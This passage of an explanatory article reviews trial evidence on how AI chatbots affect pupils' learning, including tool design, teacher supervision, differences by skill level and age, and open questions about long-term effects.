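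The best evidence is for the effect of the tool's design, because the Turkish trial compared two chatbots that used the same model in the same school. Nearly all of the harm disappeared when the chatbot was designed not to give the answer. A school can choose such a tool for its lessons, but it can't choose what pupils use on their phones at home.

Supervision probably helps too, since both teacher-led trials in the table found gains. But no trial in the table randomly varied the amount of supervision, and the teachers may have helped just by teaching well. Teachers can also rely too much on AI. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a draft paper by Sungu and colleagues, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey in 2025. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, with very little interaction,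 so the material isn't good enough.

The evidence is mixed on whether more skilled students gain more from AI. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited most. Contractor and Reyes cite a similar result for patent lawyers: after using a drafting assistant, senior lawyers did better work without AI, but junior lawyers didn't. Someone who knows the subject can ask better questions and notice what is new in the answer. But Bastani and colleagues found little or no sign that the effects differed between the groups of pupils they had planned to compare. If stronger pupils do gain more, AI could widen the gaps between pupils even where it helps nearly everyone.

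Very little is known about how AI affects young children's independent thinking. The pupils in these trials were mostly teenagers, and the science trial in Lucknow excludes anyone under 10, but the schools in QS I-GAUGE's survey teach children from kindergarten upwards. A six-year-old who is learning to write might lose more by skipping practice than a 16-year-old would, because so much later learning depends on writing, but this has not been established.

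*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review of studies, found that neither length of use nor model version made a significant difference. Such comparisons can easily miss real differences, and the ChatGPT versions compared, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Students can hand over more of their work to a model that can complete a whole project than to one that answers a single question.

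The longest trial described here lasted two years, but it tested a coaching tool and measured mathematics. Its results don't show whether a pupil who uses an unrestricted chatbot for every subject from age 11 to 18 can still follow a long argument, form her own opinion, or keep going with a hard problem. It is also unknown whether a pupil who has relied too much on AI catches up quickly once she starts practising again.

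These questions are becoming harder to test. A researcher can give a chatbot to one group of schools, but can't stop pupils in the other group from using one on a family phone. As more of them do so, the measured difference between the groups will shrink, even if AI has a large effect on each pupil.
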